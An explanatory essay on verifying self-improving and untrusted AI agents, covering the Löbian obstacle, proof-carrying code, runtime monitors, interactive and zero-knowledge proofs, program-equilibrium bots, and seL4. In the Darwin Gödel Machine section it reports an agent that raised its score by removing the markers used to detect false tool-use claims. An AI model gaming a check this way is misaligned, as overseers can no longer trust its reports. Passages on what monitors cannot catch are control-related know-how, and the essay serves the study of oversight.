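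A fixed layer does limit what an agent can become. Fallenstein and Soares expect that a self-improving AI may eventually want a completely different architecture, perhaps one spread over many computers with no single part in charge. Such a design might have no obvious place for the old `if` line, and the agent would have to show that the new design was safe as a whole.

### Gödel machines and testing

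*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) questions whether proofs make an agent more reliable. To prove anything about its environment, an agent must assume what the environment is probably like and how reliable its own memory is. These assumptions are arbitrary, so the book concludes that proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. Fallenstein and Soares agree that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but consider it a natural one for reasoning about the source code of a future version. The objection is therefore weaker when a proof is only about code.

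Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the best-known design for an agent that improves itself by proof. It runs an ordinary program while searching for a proof that switching to some particular new code would bring more expected reward than carrying on as it is, and it switches when it finds one. Fallenstein and Soares argue that, because of the Löbian obstacle, the machine can't prove that a new version using the same theory would be consistent, or that the new version would be better than the current one continuing to run. It can't prove the second claim because it can't rule out that its current theory is inconsistent, in which case it might accept a worthless proof that happened to recommend the best possible action.

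The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, keeps the self-modification but drops the proofs, because its designers considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. An AI model rewrites a programming agent's code, and the system tests each new version on programming tasks. It keeps an archive of versions to build on, including some that aren't the best so far. On SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, the agent's score rose from 20% to 50%.

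These tests measured how well the agents programmed, and no proof limited what else they did. When the researchers used the same method to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used their tools, one agent improved its score by removing the markers used to detect such claims. Testing can select better programmers without relying on Löb's theorem, but an agent can also do well on a test by interfering with it.

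### Parents and inspectors

A parent agent chooses its successor's design, so it can reject any program it doesn't understand, require a fixed layer, or keep its current code if it can't find a proof. An inspector has no say in the agent's design, so Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's answer to Rice's theorem helps an inspector only if they can refuse the agent.

The Löbian obstacle is less serious for an inspector than for a parent agent. The parent has trouble because it uses the same theory as its successor and wants the line of successors to continue indefinitely. An inspector can use stronger axioms than the agent and may need to approve only one program. An inspector who believes that whatever ZFC proves is true already accepts statement 2 for an agent that uses ZFC. They still have to establish statement 1, that this particular code acts only on valid proofs, and check that the author's definition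 of "safe" matches what they want.

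## How can a weak checker be sure about a stronger agent's program?

An inspector can require the agent's author to supply a proof, which is usually much harder to find than to check. In a 1996 experiment with small network programs, a computer took 5 to 10 seconds to find a typical safety proof and less than 3 milliseconds to check it.

### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, ran that experiment to test proof-carrying code. Their inspector was an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the whole machine. Applications run faster if they can put some of their own code inside the kernel, but an error there can corrupt everything else. The kernel therefore has to decide, almost instantly, whether to run machine code from a source it has no reason to trust. The method has four steps:

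1. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy. It defines what each instruction may do, what the kernel guarantees when it calls the code, and which rules of inference a proof may use.
2. The author writes a program and runs a standard procedure that turns its code into a logical statement, the verification condition. If this statement is true, the program can't break the policy.
3. The author proves the statement by any method and attaches the proof to the program.
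4. The kernel computes the verification condition again from the code it received and checks that the attached proof proves exactly that statement. If it does, the kernel runs the program at full speed with no further checks.

Because the kernel computes the condition itself, an author can't submit a proof about some other program. If somebody alters the code in transit, the condition normally changes and the old proof no longer fits. If they alter both and the check still succeeds, the altered program is safe too. A digital signature is weaker evidence because it shows only where a program came from, and as Necula points out in *Proof-Carrying Code*, even trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously.

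The programs in the experiment were packet filters, which examine each piece of incoming network data (a packet) and decide whether to pass it to an application. The policy let a filter read only the packet and a small scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards in its code. Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in machine-level code. IP, ARP and TCP in the table are network protocols.

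| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The usual method at the time was to interpret each filter and check every step as it ran, which was about ten times slower. The TCP filter made up for the time spent on its proof after 1,200 packets, just over a second of traffic on the measured network.

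Finding proofs was harder to automate. When Necula and Lee's theorem prover couldn't complete a proof, somebody had to add another fact about arithmetic to it. The filters had no loops, but for a 39-instruction routine with a loop, Necula and Lee had to write the loop invariant by hand. They also warned that a proof can be exponentially longer than its program, though theirs were only about three times as long.

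Their proof checker took about five pages of code, but the procedure that computes the verification condition also has to be correct. *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses* counts about 26,000 lines of trusted code in a later system of Necula's, of which 1,400 check the proof and 23,000 compute the condition. A bug in either part could let an unsafe program through. Another design reduced the trusted code to under 2,700 lines.

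Packet filters have since grown into eBPF, a widely used system for adding code to a kernel. According to *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rax* (2025), the kernel's verifier examines every possible path through the code, and the kernel rejects any program the verifier can't show to be safe. The program's author doesn't supply a proof, so the verifier has to do the whole analysis.

### A proof for the payment agent

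The same method works on the payment agent. Let `total` be the sum of all payments so far. The inspector's policy lets the agent call `send(a)` only if `a` is positive and `total + a` is at most 1,000. The agent's author supplies the loop invariant `total = spent`. `choose` runs in a sandbox, so the inspector assumes only that it returns a whole number.

The inspector's tool works backwards through the loop:

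- At the end of a pass, the invariant `total = spent` must hold.
- Just before `send(amount)`, the policy requires `amount > 0` and `total + amount <= 1000`. The invariant must also hold after the payment, so `total + amount = spent`.
- The line before that replaces `spent` with `spent + amount`, so the last requirement becomes `total + amount = spent + amount`.

The agent reaches these lines only if the test in the `if` line succeeds. The main part of the verification condition is therefore that, for all whole numbers `total`, `spent` and `amount`:

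```
if    total = spent,  amount > 0,  spent + amount <= 1000
then  amount > 0,  total + amount <= 1000,
      total + amount = spent + amount
```

The author's proof has three steps. The first conclusion is one of the assumptions. The second comes from replacing `spent` with `total` in the last assumption, and the third comes from adding `amount` to both sides of the first assumption. The rest of the condition is trivial because `total` and `spent` both start at zero and neither changes when the test fails.

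Suppose the author deletes `amount > 0` from the code. Without that assumption, the statement is false, for example when `amount` is −5,000. No valid proof exists, so the inspector rejects the program. The program would have met the specification in the first section, which limited only the sum of the payments.

### Safe programs that the checker rejects

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this kind of checker, because the checker only decides whether a finite text is a valid proof of a particular statement, not whether an arbitrary program is safe. It always finishes, and if the trusted base is correct, it never approves an unsafe program. But it rejects every program that comes without a valid proof, including safe ones.

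Some safe programs have no proof of safety. If the inspector accepts only ZFC proofs, one example is an agent that pays out only if ZFC is inconsistent.

Other programs have proofs that are far too long to use. Suppose somebody claims that a safe program of *n* characters, if it has a safety proof at all, has one of at most *f*(*n*) characters, where *f* is a function that a computer can calculate. We can refute the claim with a new version of `defiant`:

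```
def defiant():
    me = own_text()
    if some text of up to f(len(me)) characters proves me safe:
        harm()
```

The search always finishes, because there are finitely many texts to try. If it found a proof that `defiant` is safe, `defiant` would do harm, and the proof's conclusion would be false. So if the axioms are reliable, the search finds nothing and `defiant` stops harmlessly. A step-by-step record of that run is a proof that `defiant` is safe, but every proof of this is longer than *f*(*n*). The argument works for any computable *f*, even 2^(2^*n*), so no computable function limits how long safety proofs can be.

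If a useful program is hard to verify, its author can usually change it. Necula and Lee suggest adding run-time checks at well-chosen points, which makes the proof easier but the program somewhat slower.

### Languages that make proofs easier

Some programming languages guarantee certain properties for every program they accept. A type system sorts values into types, such as numbers, text and lists, and a type checker rejects programs that might use a value in the wrong way. Necula and Lee took inspiration from Standard ML. A theorem about that language guarantees that every program that passes its type checker is safe in a precisely defined sense.

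Types can also protect a spending limit. Suppose `send` accepts only values of the type `ApprovedPayment`, and only one short function can create or use them. The type checker then guarantees that the rest of the program, even if it is a million lines long, cannot send money, so the inspector needs proof only that this function enforces the limit. Type checkers are sound but incomplete. Many languages also have types too simple to express a rule such as "never read past the end of this list", so programs in those languages have to check it while running.

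Other languages accept only programs that halt. The packet filters could only jump forwards, so they ran each instruction at most once. The proof assistants Rocq and Lean are more flexible and normally allow a function to call itself if each call works on something smaller than the last.

No such language can express every program that halts. Suppose one of them could express its own interpreter, `run(p, x)`, which returns the output of program `p` on input `x`. It could then also express this function:

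```
def more(p):
    return run(p, p) + 1
```

If `more` were given its own text, it would halt and return a number one greater than the number it returns, which is impossible. The interpreter halts on all the language's programs, but its author has to write it in another language. An agent's author may never need the programs that such a language can't express, but a program that always halts can still send too much money.

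### Checking each action as it happens

An inspector who can't prove anything about an agent can still put a monitor around it. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* works out which rules a monitor can enforce if it sees only the agent's steps and can only stop the agent before a forbidden one. For instance, such a monitor can stop an agent from sending messages after reading a file, because it only has to record whether the agent has read a file.

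Such a monitor can enforce a rule exactly only if the rule meets two conditions. First, whether a run breaks the rule must depend only on that run, not on what the agent might have done in others. Second, any run that breaks the rule must do so at a definite step, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation. The $1,000 limit meets both conditions.

"Deliver everything that customers pay for" doesn't meet the second condition. A monitor can block a seller's other actions until the seller delivers, but the seller can still do nothing.

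Secrecy rules don't meet the first condition. Suppose an agent's payments must not reveal its owner's salary. A payment of $37 may be innocent or a coded message, depending on what the agent would have paid if the salary had been different. The monitor sees only one salary and one payment, so it can't tell which. It could enforce a stricter rule, such as no payments after the agent has looked up the salary, but this would also block harmless payments. An inspector who has the code may be able to prove that the salary never affects any payment.

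A monitor also has to be able to prevent the forbidden event. It can't stop time, so it can't guarantee that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a file, but it can enforce a limit of ten program steps by halting the agent before the eleventh.

The monitor has to see every relevant action, and the agent must not be able to tamper with the monitor. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some buried deep inside it, and that the rule's author has to find them all.

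Engineers can also make a proof easier to find by building the monitor into the program, as in the `if` line of the payment agent. Necula and Lee tried this with their packet filters by inserting a check before each memory access and then proving that the edited filters were safe. The original filters ran about 25% faster because their own safety proofs made these checks unnecessary.

### Programs that change after the check

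Proof-carrying code assumes that the program won't change after the inspector approves it. Amin extends the idea to programs that rewrite themselves. Researchers built languages with this ability in the 1980s but found it almost impossible to reason about programs written in them. If other code can inspect an expression's text, even replacing `x + x` with `2 * x` may change a program's results. Mitchell Wand showed that in one such language, two pieces of code are always interchangeable only if they are identical apart from variable names.

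Amin argues that such languages are worth revisiting because proof checkers have become practical and language models can propose a change together with its proof. The gate checks proofs the same way whether the proposal comes from a person, a language model or a blind search. In Amin's example, each accepted change preserves the results of existing programs, so any series of accepted changes does too.

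That condition doesn't restrict what new code may do, so it wouldn't be enough for an agent with a bank account. The inspector could instead require each change to come with a proof that the new version obeys the spending policy. Amin leaves open which self-modifying systems are incompatible with which kinds of gate.

### Checking by random questions

If NP and coNP differ, some safe circuits have no reasonably short proof of safety. An inspector can still become almost certain that such a circuit is safe by asking a more powerful machine random questions about it.

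In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with very little computing power that a claim is true. If the claim is true, an honest prover succeeds with probability at least 2/3, and if it is false, no prover succeeds with probability above 1/3. Repeating the conversation enough times makes both kinds of error arbitrarily rare.

Adi Shamir showed the main result, IP = PSPACE, on 26 December 1989, according to *Lecture Notes 22* from a Boston University course. IP is the class of yes/no questions for which a "yes" has an interactive proof. PSPACE is the class of yes/no questions a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, with no limit on time. The question of whether a program avoids the bad output on every input is in PSPACE, because a computer can try the inputs one at a time and reuse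 the same memory. Interaction doesn't help with undecidable questions, since they are outside PSPACE.

The main tool is the sum-check protocol, which lets the checker confirm how many inputs trigger a bad output without trying them all. We first turn logic into arithmetic by replacing "*x* and *y*" with *xy*, "not *x*" with 1 − *x*, and "*x* or *y*" with *x* + *y* − *xy*. The resulting formula equals 1 for each bad input and 0 for every other input, so its sum over all inputs is the number of bad ones.

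For example, a tiny circuit might give a bad output only when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0. Its formula is *f*(*x*, *y*) = *x*(1 − *y*), and the true count of bad inputs is 1. A dishonest prover claims it is 0. All arithmetic is modulo 7, so only remainders after division by 7 matter.

1. The verifier asks for *f*(*x*, 0) + *f*(*x*, 1) as a formula in *x*. The true answer is *x*, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, which would expose the lie. The prover sends 1 − 2*x* instead, whose values add up to 0.
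2. The verifier picks a random number for *x*, say 3. The prover's formula gives −5, which is the same as 2, so the prover now has to defend the claim that *f*(3, 0) + *f*(3, 1) = 2. The true value is 3.
3. The verifier asks for *f*(3, *y*) as a formula in *y*. The true answer is 3 − 3*y*, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The prover sends the constant 1, because 1 + 1 = 2.
4. The verifier picks a random number for *y*, say 4, and works out *f*(3, 4) for itself. The result is −9, which is the same as 5. The prover's formula gives 1, so the verifier rejects the claim.

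Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so each false formula agrees with the true one for at most one of the seven numbers the verifier might pick. The verifier would have accepted this prover's false claim only if it had picked 5 for *x* or, in the second round, 3 for *y*. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) give the general bound. With *m* inputs, a formula of degree at most *d* in each, and arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most *md*/*p*. For 100 inputs, a degree of 1,000 and a 128-bit prime, that is less than 1 in 10^33, and the verifier asks 100 questions instead of trying 2^100 combinations of inputs.

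The prover, however, may need about 2^100 steps, more than any real machine can do. The notes also describe a 2008 protocol by Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum for proving that somebody carried out a computation correctly. In this protocol, the prover's work is at most a fixed power of the size of the computation. The verifier's work depends mainly on the length of the input and the number of stages that must run in sequence. This suits neural networks, which do huge numbers of multiplications in comparatively few layers. An inspector who lacked the computing power to run an agent's network could use this kind of protocol to check that a decision came from that network, but not that the decision was good.

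### Models that prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verification algorithm. A proof gives a guarantee about a particular answer, which a model's average accuracy does not.

Amit and colleagues trained a transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove each result. These proofs can be very short. A proof that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 needs only the facts that 6 divides both and that 6 = 3 × 18 − 48. Any number that divides both 48 and 18 must also divide 3 × 18 − 48, so it can't be larger than 6.

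*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the protection against false answers covers every possible prover, but the model's ability to prove true answers is guaranteed only on average over some range of inputs. An inspector can accept the weaker guarantee because, when the model fails on an unusual input, the only consequence is that a correct answer is rejected.

The method needs a verification algorithm, and nobody has one for "this invoice is genuine". *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies verifiers that are trained networks, so nobody has to write the algorithm by hand, but the guarantee is no longer automatic. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem what can be guaranteed when a limited, trusted verifier learns from a stronger, untrusted prover. Using a person as the verifier adds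 another difficulty, because the classical theorems assume that the verifier carries out every check exactly.

### Proofs about hidden code

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose an author knows how to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. The author randomly swaps the colours and seals each country's colour in a separate envelope. The verifier picks a border and opens the envelopes for the two countries it separates. If the colours differ, the author and verifier repeat the process with a new random swap.

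If the author is lying, at least one border has matching colours or an invalid card. With 1,000 borders, each round has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the lie, so the chance that it goes undetected for 20,000 rounds is at most about 1 in 500 million. The verifier learns nothing about the colouring, because each round reveals only two different colours chosen at random.

Computers replace the envelopes with cryptographic commitments, short codes that fix a document's contents without revealing them. Map colouring is NP-complete, so we can translate any claim with a short, checkable proof into a claim about a map. An agent's author could therefore publish a commitment to the code and prove in zero knowledge that they have a valid proof of its safety, without revealing the code or the proof.

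*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) proposes something similar for automated decisions about visas, loans and tax audits. An agency commits to its decision rule, a person's data and the outcome. It then proves in zero knowledge that the rule gives that outcome for that data. If the person goes to court, the judge can order the agency to open the commitments. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) applies zero-knowledge proofs to machine-learning models. The models' owners want to keep them secret and can rarely find an auditor that both they and their users trust. *Show Me You Comply… Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) proposes making such proofs a routine part of developing and running AI systems.

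Kroll and colleagues conclude that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision process is fair. Disclosure is often insufficient because even experts struggle to predict what code will do. Programmers hold a contest for harmful code that looks innocent, and back doors went unnoticed for years in security products that experts had reviewed. The source code of a machine-learning system may reveal only how it learns, not the rule it has learned. People also can't tell whether the disclosed rule was the one applied to them. For example, a corrupt official in charge of a visa lottery could rerun the disclosed program until a favored person won.

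These objections apply to source code without a proof. The payment agent's code and its three-step proof are enough to establish the spending limit, as long as the inspector knows that the agent is running this code.

Kroll and colleagues say that disclosing a rule is often unnecessary, because commitments and zero-knowledge proofs can establish particular facts about it while it stays hidden. They add that a proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is detailed enough, lawful or good policy. Hiding the code makes it harder to judge whether the specification is adequate. If the payment agent's code lacked the test `amount > 0`, an inspector who read it might notice that the agent could send a negative amount, but one who had only a zero-knowledge proof that the payments never add up to more than $1,000 would have to think of that possibility unprompted.

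## What can programs establish by reading each other's code?

Thought experiments about AI often assume that one agent reads another's source code and learns how it makes decisions. In a forum post, *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much*, a reader objected that Rice's theorem rules this out. By this argument, an agent couldn't even work out how it makes its own decisions, so meeting an exact copy of itself wouldn't help. Replies to the post answered that the theorem rules out a method that works for all programs but doesn't rule out proofs about particular ones.

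Open-source game theory studies games in which each player is a program that reads the other player's code before it moves. Researchers in this field have worked out what some of these programs can prove about each other.

### A game between programs

Suppose two agents agree to swap items by post. Each item is worth $1 to its current owner and $2 to the other agent. Each agent has to decide whether to send its item without knowing what the other has done. An agent cooperates if it sends its item and defects if it keeps it. The table shows the value of what an agent ends up with.

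| | The other agent cooperates | The other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $2 | $0 |
| **You defect** | $3 | $1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever the other agent does, you get $1 more by defecting than by cooperating. If the agents play only once, neither can punish the other later, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect. Each then gets $1, although each would have got $2 if both had cooperated.

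In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which the owners choose programs instead of actions. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither owner could do better by submitting a different program while the other program stayed the same. Two programs that always defect are one example. Two copies of CliqueBot are another:

```
def clique_bot(opponent):
    if opponent == own_text():
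        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

The copies cooperate and get $2 each. If one owner switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects, so the owner who switched gets at most $1.

CliqueBot avoids the difficulty in the forum post because it checks a textual property, whether the other program's code is identical to its own. Two identical programs with identical inputs do the same thing, so CliqueBot can be sure what its copy will do without analysing any code.

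Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, credit the idea to earlier authors, including J. V. Howard in 1988, but consider it too brittle. CliqueBot defects against a program that differs from it only in a comment, or that does the same thing but is written in another programming language. CliqueBot's author could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to examine each one in advance.

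### Looking for a proof of cooperation

FairBot looks for a proof about what its opponent will do:

```
def fair_bot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent cooperates with fair_bot":
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof in PA that its opponent will too, so if PA proves only true statements, nobody can exploit FairBot by keeping their item while FairBot sends its own.

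Two FairBots seem bound to defect, since each needs a proof about the other before it will cooperate. In fact they cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. Barasz and colleagues give the following argument:

1. If A has a proof, FairBot 2 finds it and cooperates, so B is true. Likewise, if B has a proof, A is true. PA can prove both of these facts from the two programs' code.
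2. A proof of "A and B" would provide a proof of A and a proof of B. PA therefore proves that if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves "A and B".
4. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

Löb's theorem prevented an agent from approving its successor, but here it lets two FairBots each prove that the other will cooperate. The argument doesn't work for mutual defection because a FairBot doesn't respond to a proof that its opponent will defect. The FairBots don't need the same source code, programming language, or even axioms, as long as their theories have enough in common.

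FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and get $3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take the $3. Before it cooperates, PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It has to look for this proof in a stronger theory, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because it finds no proof that the program will cooperate. To be sure that no such proof exists, we have to know that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove.

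### Searching within a budget

FairBot might search forever, so no real computer could run it as defined. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, has it check only proofs of up to *k* characters and defect if none of them works. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* names this version DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and compares it with CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection". When *k* is large enough, they behave as follows:

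| Opponent | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Cooperates | Defects |
| A program that always defects | Defects | Defects |
| A program that cooperates, but whose code is too tangled to analyse | Defects | Cooperates |
| A program that defects, but whose code is too tangled to analyse | Defects | Cooperates and loses its item |

Two CUPODs defect for the same reason that two DUPOCs cooperate, although CUPOD seems friendlier because it cooperates by default. A proof that two CUPODs will defect would make them defect, and a bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that such a proof exists. When the researchers described two DUPOCs to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% wrongly guessed that the searches would run out and both programs would defect.

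The limit on proof length matters even against the simplest opponents. CUPOD cooperates with a program that always defects if the limit is ten characters, because no proof that the program defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, CUPOD finds a proof and defects.

Critch also proved that any two programs, not only DUPOCs, will cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, provided that their budgets are large enough and increase with the length of the opponent's code. A similar result holds for programs that act partly at random. If each program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate with probability at least 95%, and cooperates with probability 95% if it finds one, both will cooperate at least 90% of the time.

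Trying every text of up to *k* characters takes time that grows exponentially with *k*. But the order of the search doesn't affect the outcome, so programs that try the right proof first can finish in a fraction of a second. An agent could therefore speed up the search by sending a suggested proof with its code, as in proof-carrying code.

### Running the opponent

A program could also predict its opponent by running it. If both programs do this, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither ever finishes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a solution that Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer have analysed, in which a program occasionally acts without running its opponent. For example:

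```
def simulation_bot(opponent):
    if random() < 0.05:
        return "cooperate"
    return run(opponent, own_text())
```

When two copies of `simulation_bot` play each other, each nested run has a 5% chance of being the last, so there are about 20 on average. The innermost one cooperates, and all the others copy it. A program that always defects gets $3 in 5% of games and $1 in the rest, an average of $1.10, so its owner would do better to submit a cooperative program and get $2. However, `simulation_bot` loses its item in 5% of its games against defectors. It also never finishes if its opponent gets stuck in a loop, whereas DUPOC doesn't run its opponent and always halts.

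Another way to avoid endless simulation is to test the opponent on a simpler program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a program that does this, called TitForTatBot. It runs its opponent against a program that always cooperates, then copies the opponent's move. This test can mislead TitForTatBot, because the opponent may treat it differently from the test program. For example, OBot cooperates only with programs that would cooperate even with a constant defector. The test program would, so OBot cooperates in the test, and TitForTatBot cooperates with OBot. But TitForTatBot wouldn't cooperate with a constant defector, so OBot defects against it.

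### Computer-checked results

Duclaux and colleagues formalised the bounded theory in about 159,000 lines of Lean code. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it over two months, and Lean's proof checker confirmed every theorem.

The work corrected a mistake about a program called DIMCID, which defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* had posed an easy exercise about how DIMCID treats a program that always cooperates, and answered that both cooperate. In fact, with a large enough budget, DIMCID defects against everyone. If it finds a proof of the statement, it defects, so "I cooperate" is false and the whole statement is true whatever the opponent does. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and the bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that such a proof exists. Three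 experts had published the wrong answer even though they could read all of the program's few lines of code.

Duclaux and colleagues also settled what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in DUPOC gives CUPOD. The earlier paper considered an argument from this symmetry but pointed out a gap, because the swap doesn't change the proof checker that both programs use. Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by building a proof system in which swapping the two words turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length.

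In this system, swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" in two programs reverses both of their actions. Swapping them in DUPOC and CUPOD turns each program into the other, so the two must take opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever their shared budget.

The researchers studied 78 pairings among 12 programs and settled 69 of them. The other nine depend on whether a program can prove, within its search limit, that another program's search for a proof fails. One of the nine pairs DUPOC with a "troll" that defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent is CUPOD. DUPOC isn't CUPOD, so the troll finds no proof and cooperates. To cooperate in return, DUPOC has to prove that the troll's search fails, and this proof may be longer than DUPOC's search limit allows. Determining whether it is too long is at least as hard as answering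 an open question in logic, which is whether a proof system can prove in about *k* symbols that none of its own proofs of about *k* symbols leads to a contradiction. DUPOC may therefore defect against a program that is certain to cooperate with it.

### The unknown threshold

Critch's theorem shows that two DUPOCs cooperate once the budget exceeds some threshold, but nobody knows how large that threshold is. Levine lists this as an open problem, and writes that a practical bound would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". He suggests starting with two particular agents and a weak proof system, and computing the smallest *k* at which they cooperate.

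According to Levine, researchers would also have to establish a condition of Critch's theorem that he calls internal domination. The term probably refers to a step in the proof that compares several length limits. These limits have to grow faster than roughly the logarithm of *k*, because even writing down *k* takes about that many characters. One limit must eventually overtake another, and the proof system that the programs use must be able to prove that it does.

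Duclaux and colleagues proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem for their own system without relying on the efficiency assumptions in earlier work. Their proof still doesn't calculate the threshold, but it does imply a lower limit, because a proof in their system is at least as long as the statement it proves, and that statement has to identify the opponent's whole program. If the program contains a billion weights that nobody can describe more briefly, the budget has to be at least about a billion symbols, however simple the reasoning is.

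### Partial transparency

Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that get only hints about their opponent. Their experiment used eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, TitForTatBot, OBot and the two whose move never changes. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1, instead of the 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the table above.

Each program received a list of probabilities for which of the eight programs it was facing, instead of its opponent's code. It cooperated if the total probability of the programs it would cooperate with reached a threshold called its caution. Transparency was the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that these probabilities removed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

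The researchers tested every combination of 101 levels of transparency and nine levels of caution. For each, they calculated all the equilibria and then simulated populations in which more successful programs became more common. Hints based on behaviour tend to make it hard to tell apart programs that act alike, while hints based on text tend to do this for programs whose code looks alike. With caution at 0.8 and hints based on behaviour, both programs defected in every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every simulated population reached full cooperation. The table shows the lowest transparency at which this happened for different levels of caution.

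| Caution | Hints based on behaviour | Hints based on text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These thresholds depend on the assumption that DUPOC doesn't find the proofs it needs in the unsettled pairings. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but for more cautious programs cooperation also appeared and then disappeared at lower levels of transparency.

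With full transparency, all 1,000 simulated populations ended in full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in every one. With two trolls added, one that defects only against DUPOC and one that defects only against CUPOD, 97.5% of populations still reached full cooperation.

The programs in the experiment had a much easier task than a real inspector would. The researchers had already worked out how the eight programs treat each other, and the only uncertainty was which of them a program was facing. An inspector who receives an unfamiliar agent has no list of possible agents whose behavior is already known.

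Duclaux and colleagues also proved that information about another program is useless if it doesn't restrict what that program can do. If each owner can always change their program's action without changing what the other program observes, and nobody chooses a program at random, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both programs therefore defect. The same result applies when the programs see only each other's results on a fixed set of tests that doesn't include the real game.

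### Who gains by disclosing code

FairBot and DUPOC succeed partly because they need to prove only one fact, that this opponent will cooperate with them in this game. They would cooperate even with a program that defects against every other program. An inspector who wants to know whether an agent is safe in general needs a specification that covers much more, but one who wants to know only whether it will stay within a spending limit needs to prove a similarly narrow property.

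The theory also assumes that every program halts against every other, which an inspector can ensure by imposing a time limit. Barasz and colleagues call their set-up artificial, mainly because the programs exchange their code with perfect reliability and may need impractically long computations. Remote attestation can help with the exchange of code, but it can't shorten the computations.

DUPOC rewards only programs that are both cooperative and easy to verify. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* points out that opponents written in "spaghetti code" get no reward, even if they would have cooperated. CUPOD creates the opposite incentive, because a program that will defect can take CUPOD's item if its code is too tangled to analyse, whereas readable code would reveal the defection.

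An inspector who refuses any agent without a proof that it is safe acts like DUPOC. DUPOC defects against a safe agent that is impossible to analyse, just as it does against a defector, so the safe agent gains nothing by disclosing its code.

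## What has been proved about real systems, and what do the proofs leave open?

Program verification has produced a few proofs about software that people use. Most of these programs are only thousands of lines long, and their developers usually designed them with the proof in mind.

### A kernel and a compiler

The seL4 kernel controls a computer and keeps its programs from interfering with one another. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the original kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The team verified 7,500 lines of the C. The proof is 200,000 lines long, about 27 for each verified line, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked all of it. The project took about 25 person-years. Roughly twelve went into verifying the kernel, and most of the rest went into tools and proof libraries.

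The main theorem is that the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification describes. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues also prove that the machine code correctly implements the C and that the kernel enforces its access rules, so that one program can't change another's data without permission.

The proof of the payment agent's spending limit assumed that `choose` can't change `spent` or call `send` itself. That assumption follows from seL4's access theorem if `choose` runs as a separate program on the kernel, without permission to write to the ledger or contact the bank. Somebody still has to set the permissions correctly, because the kernel enforces whatever permissions it is given.

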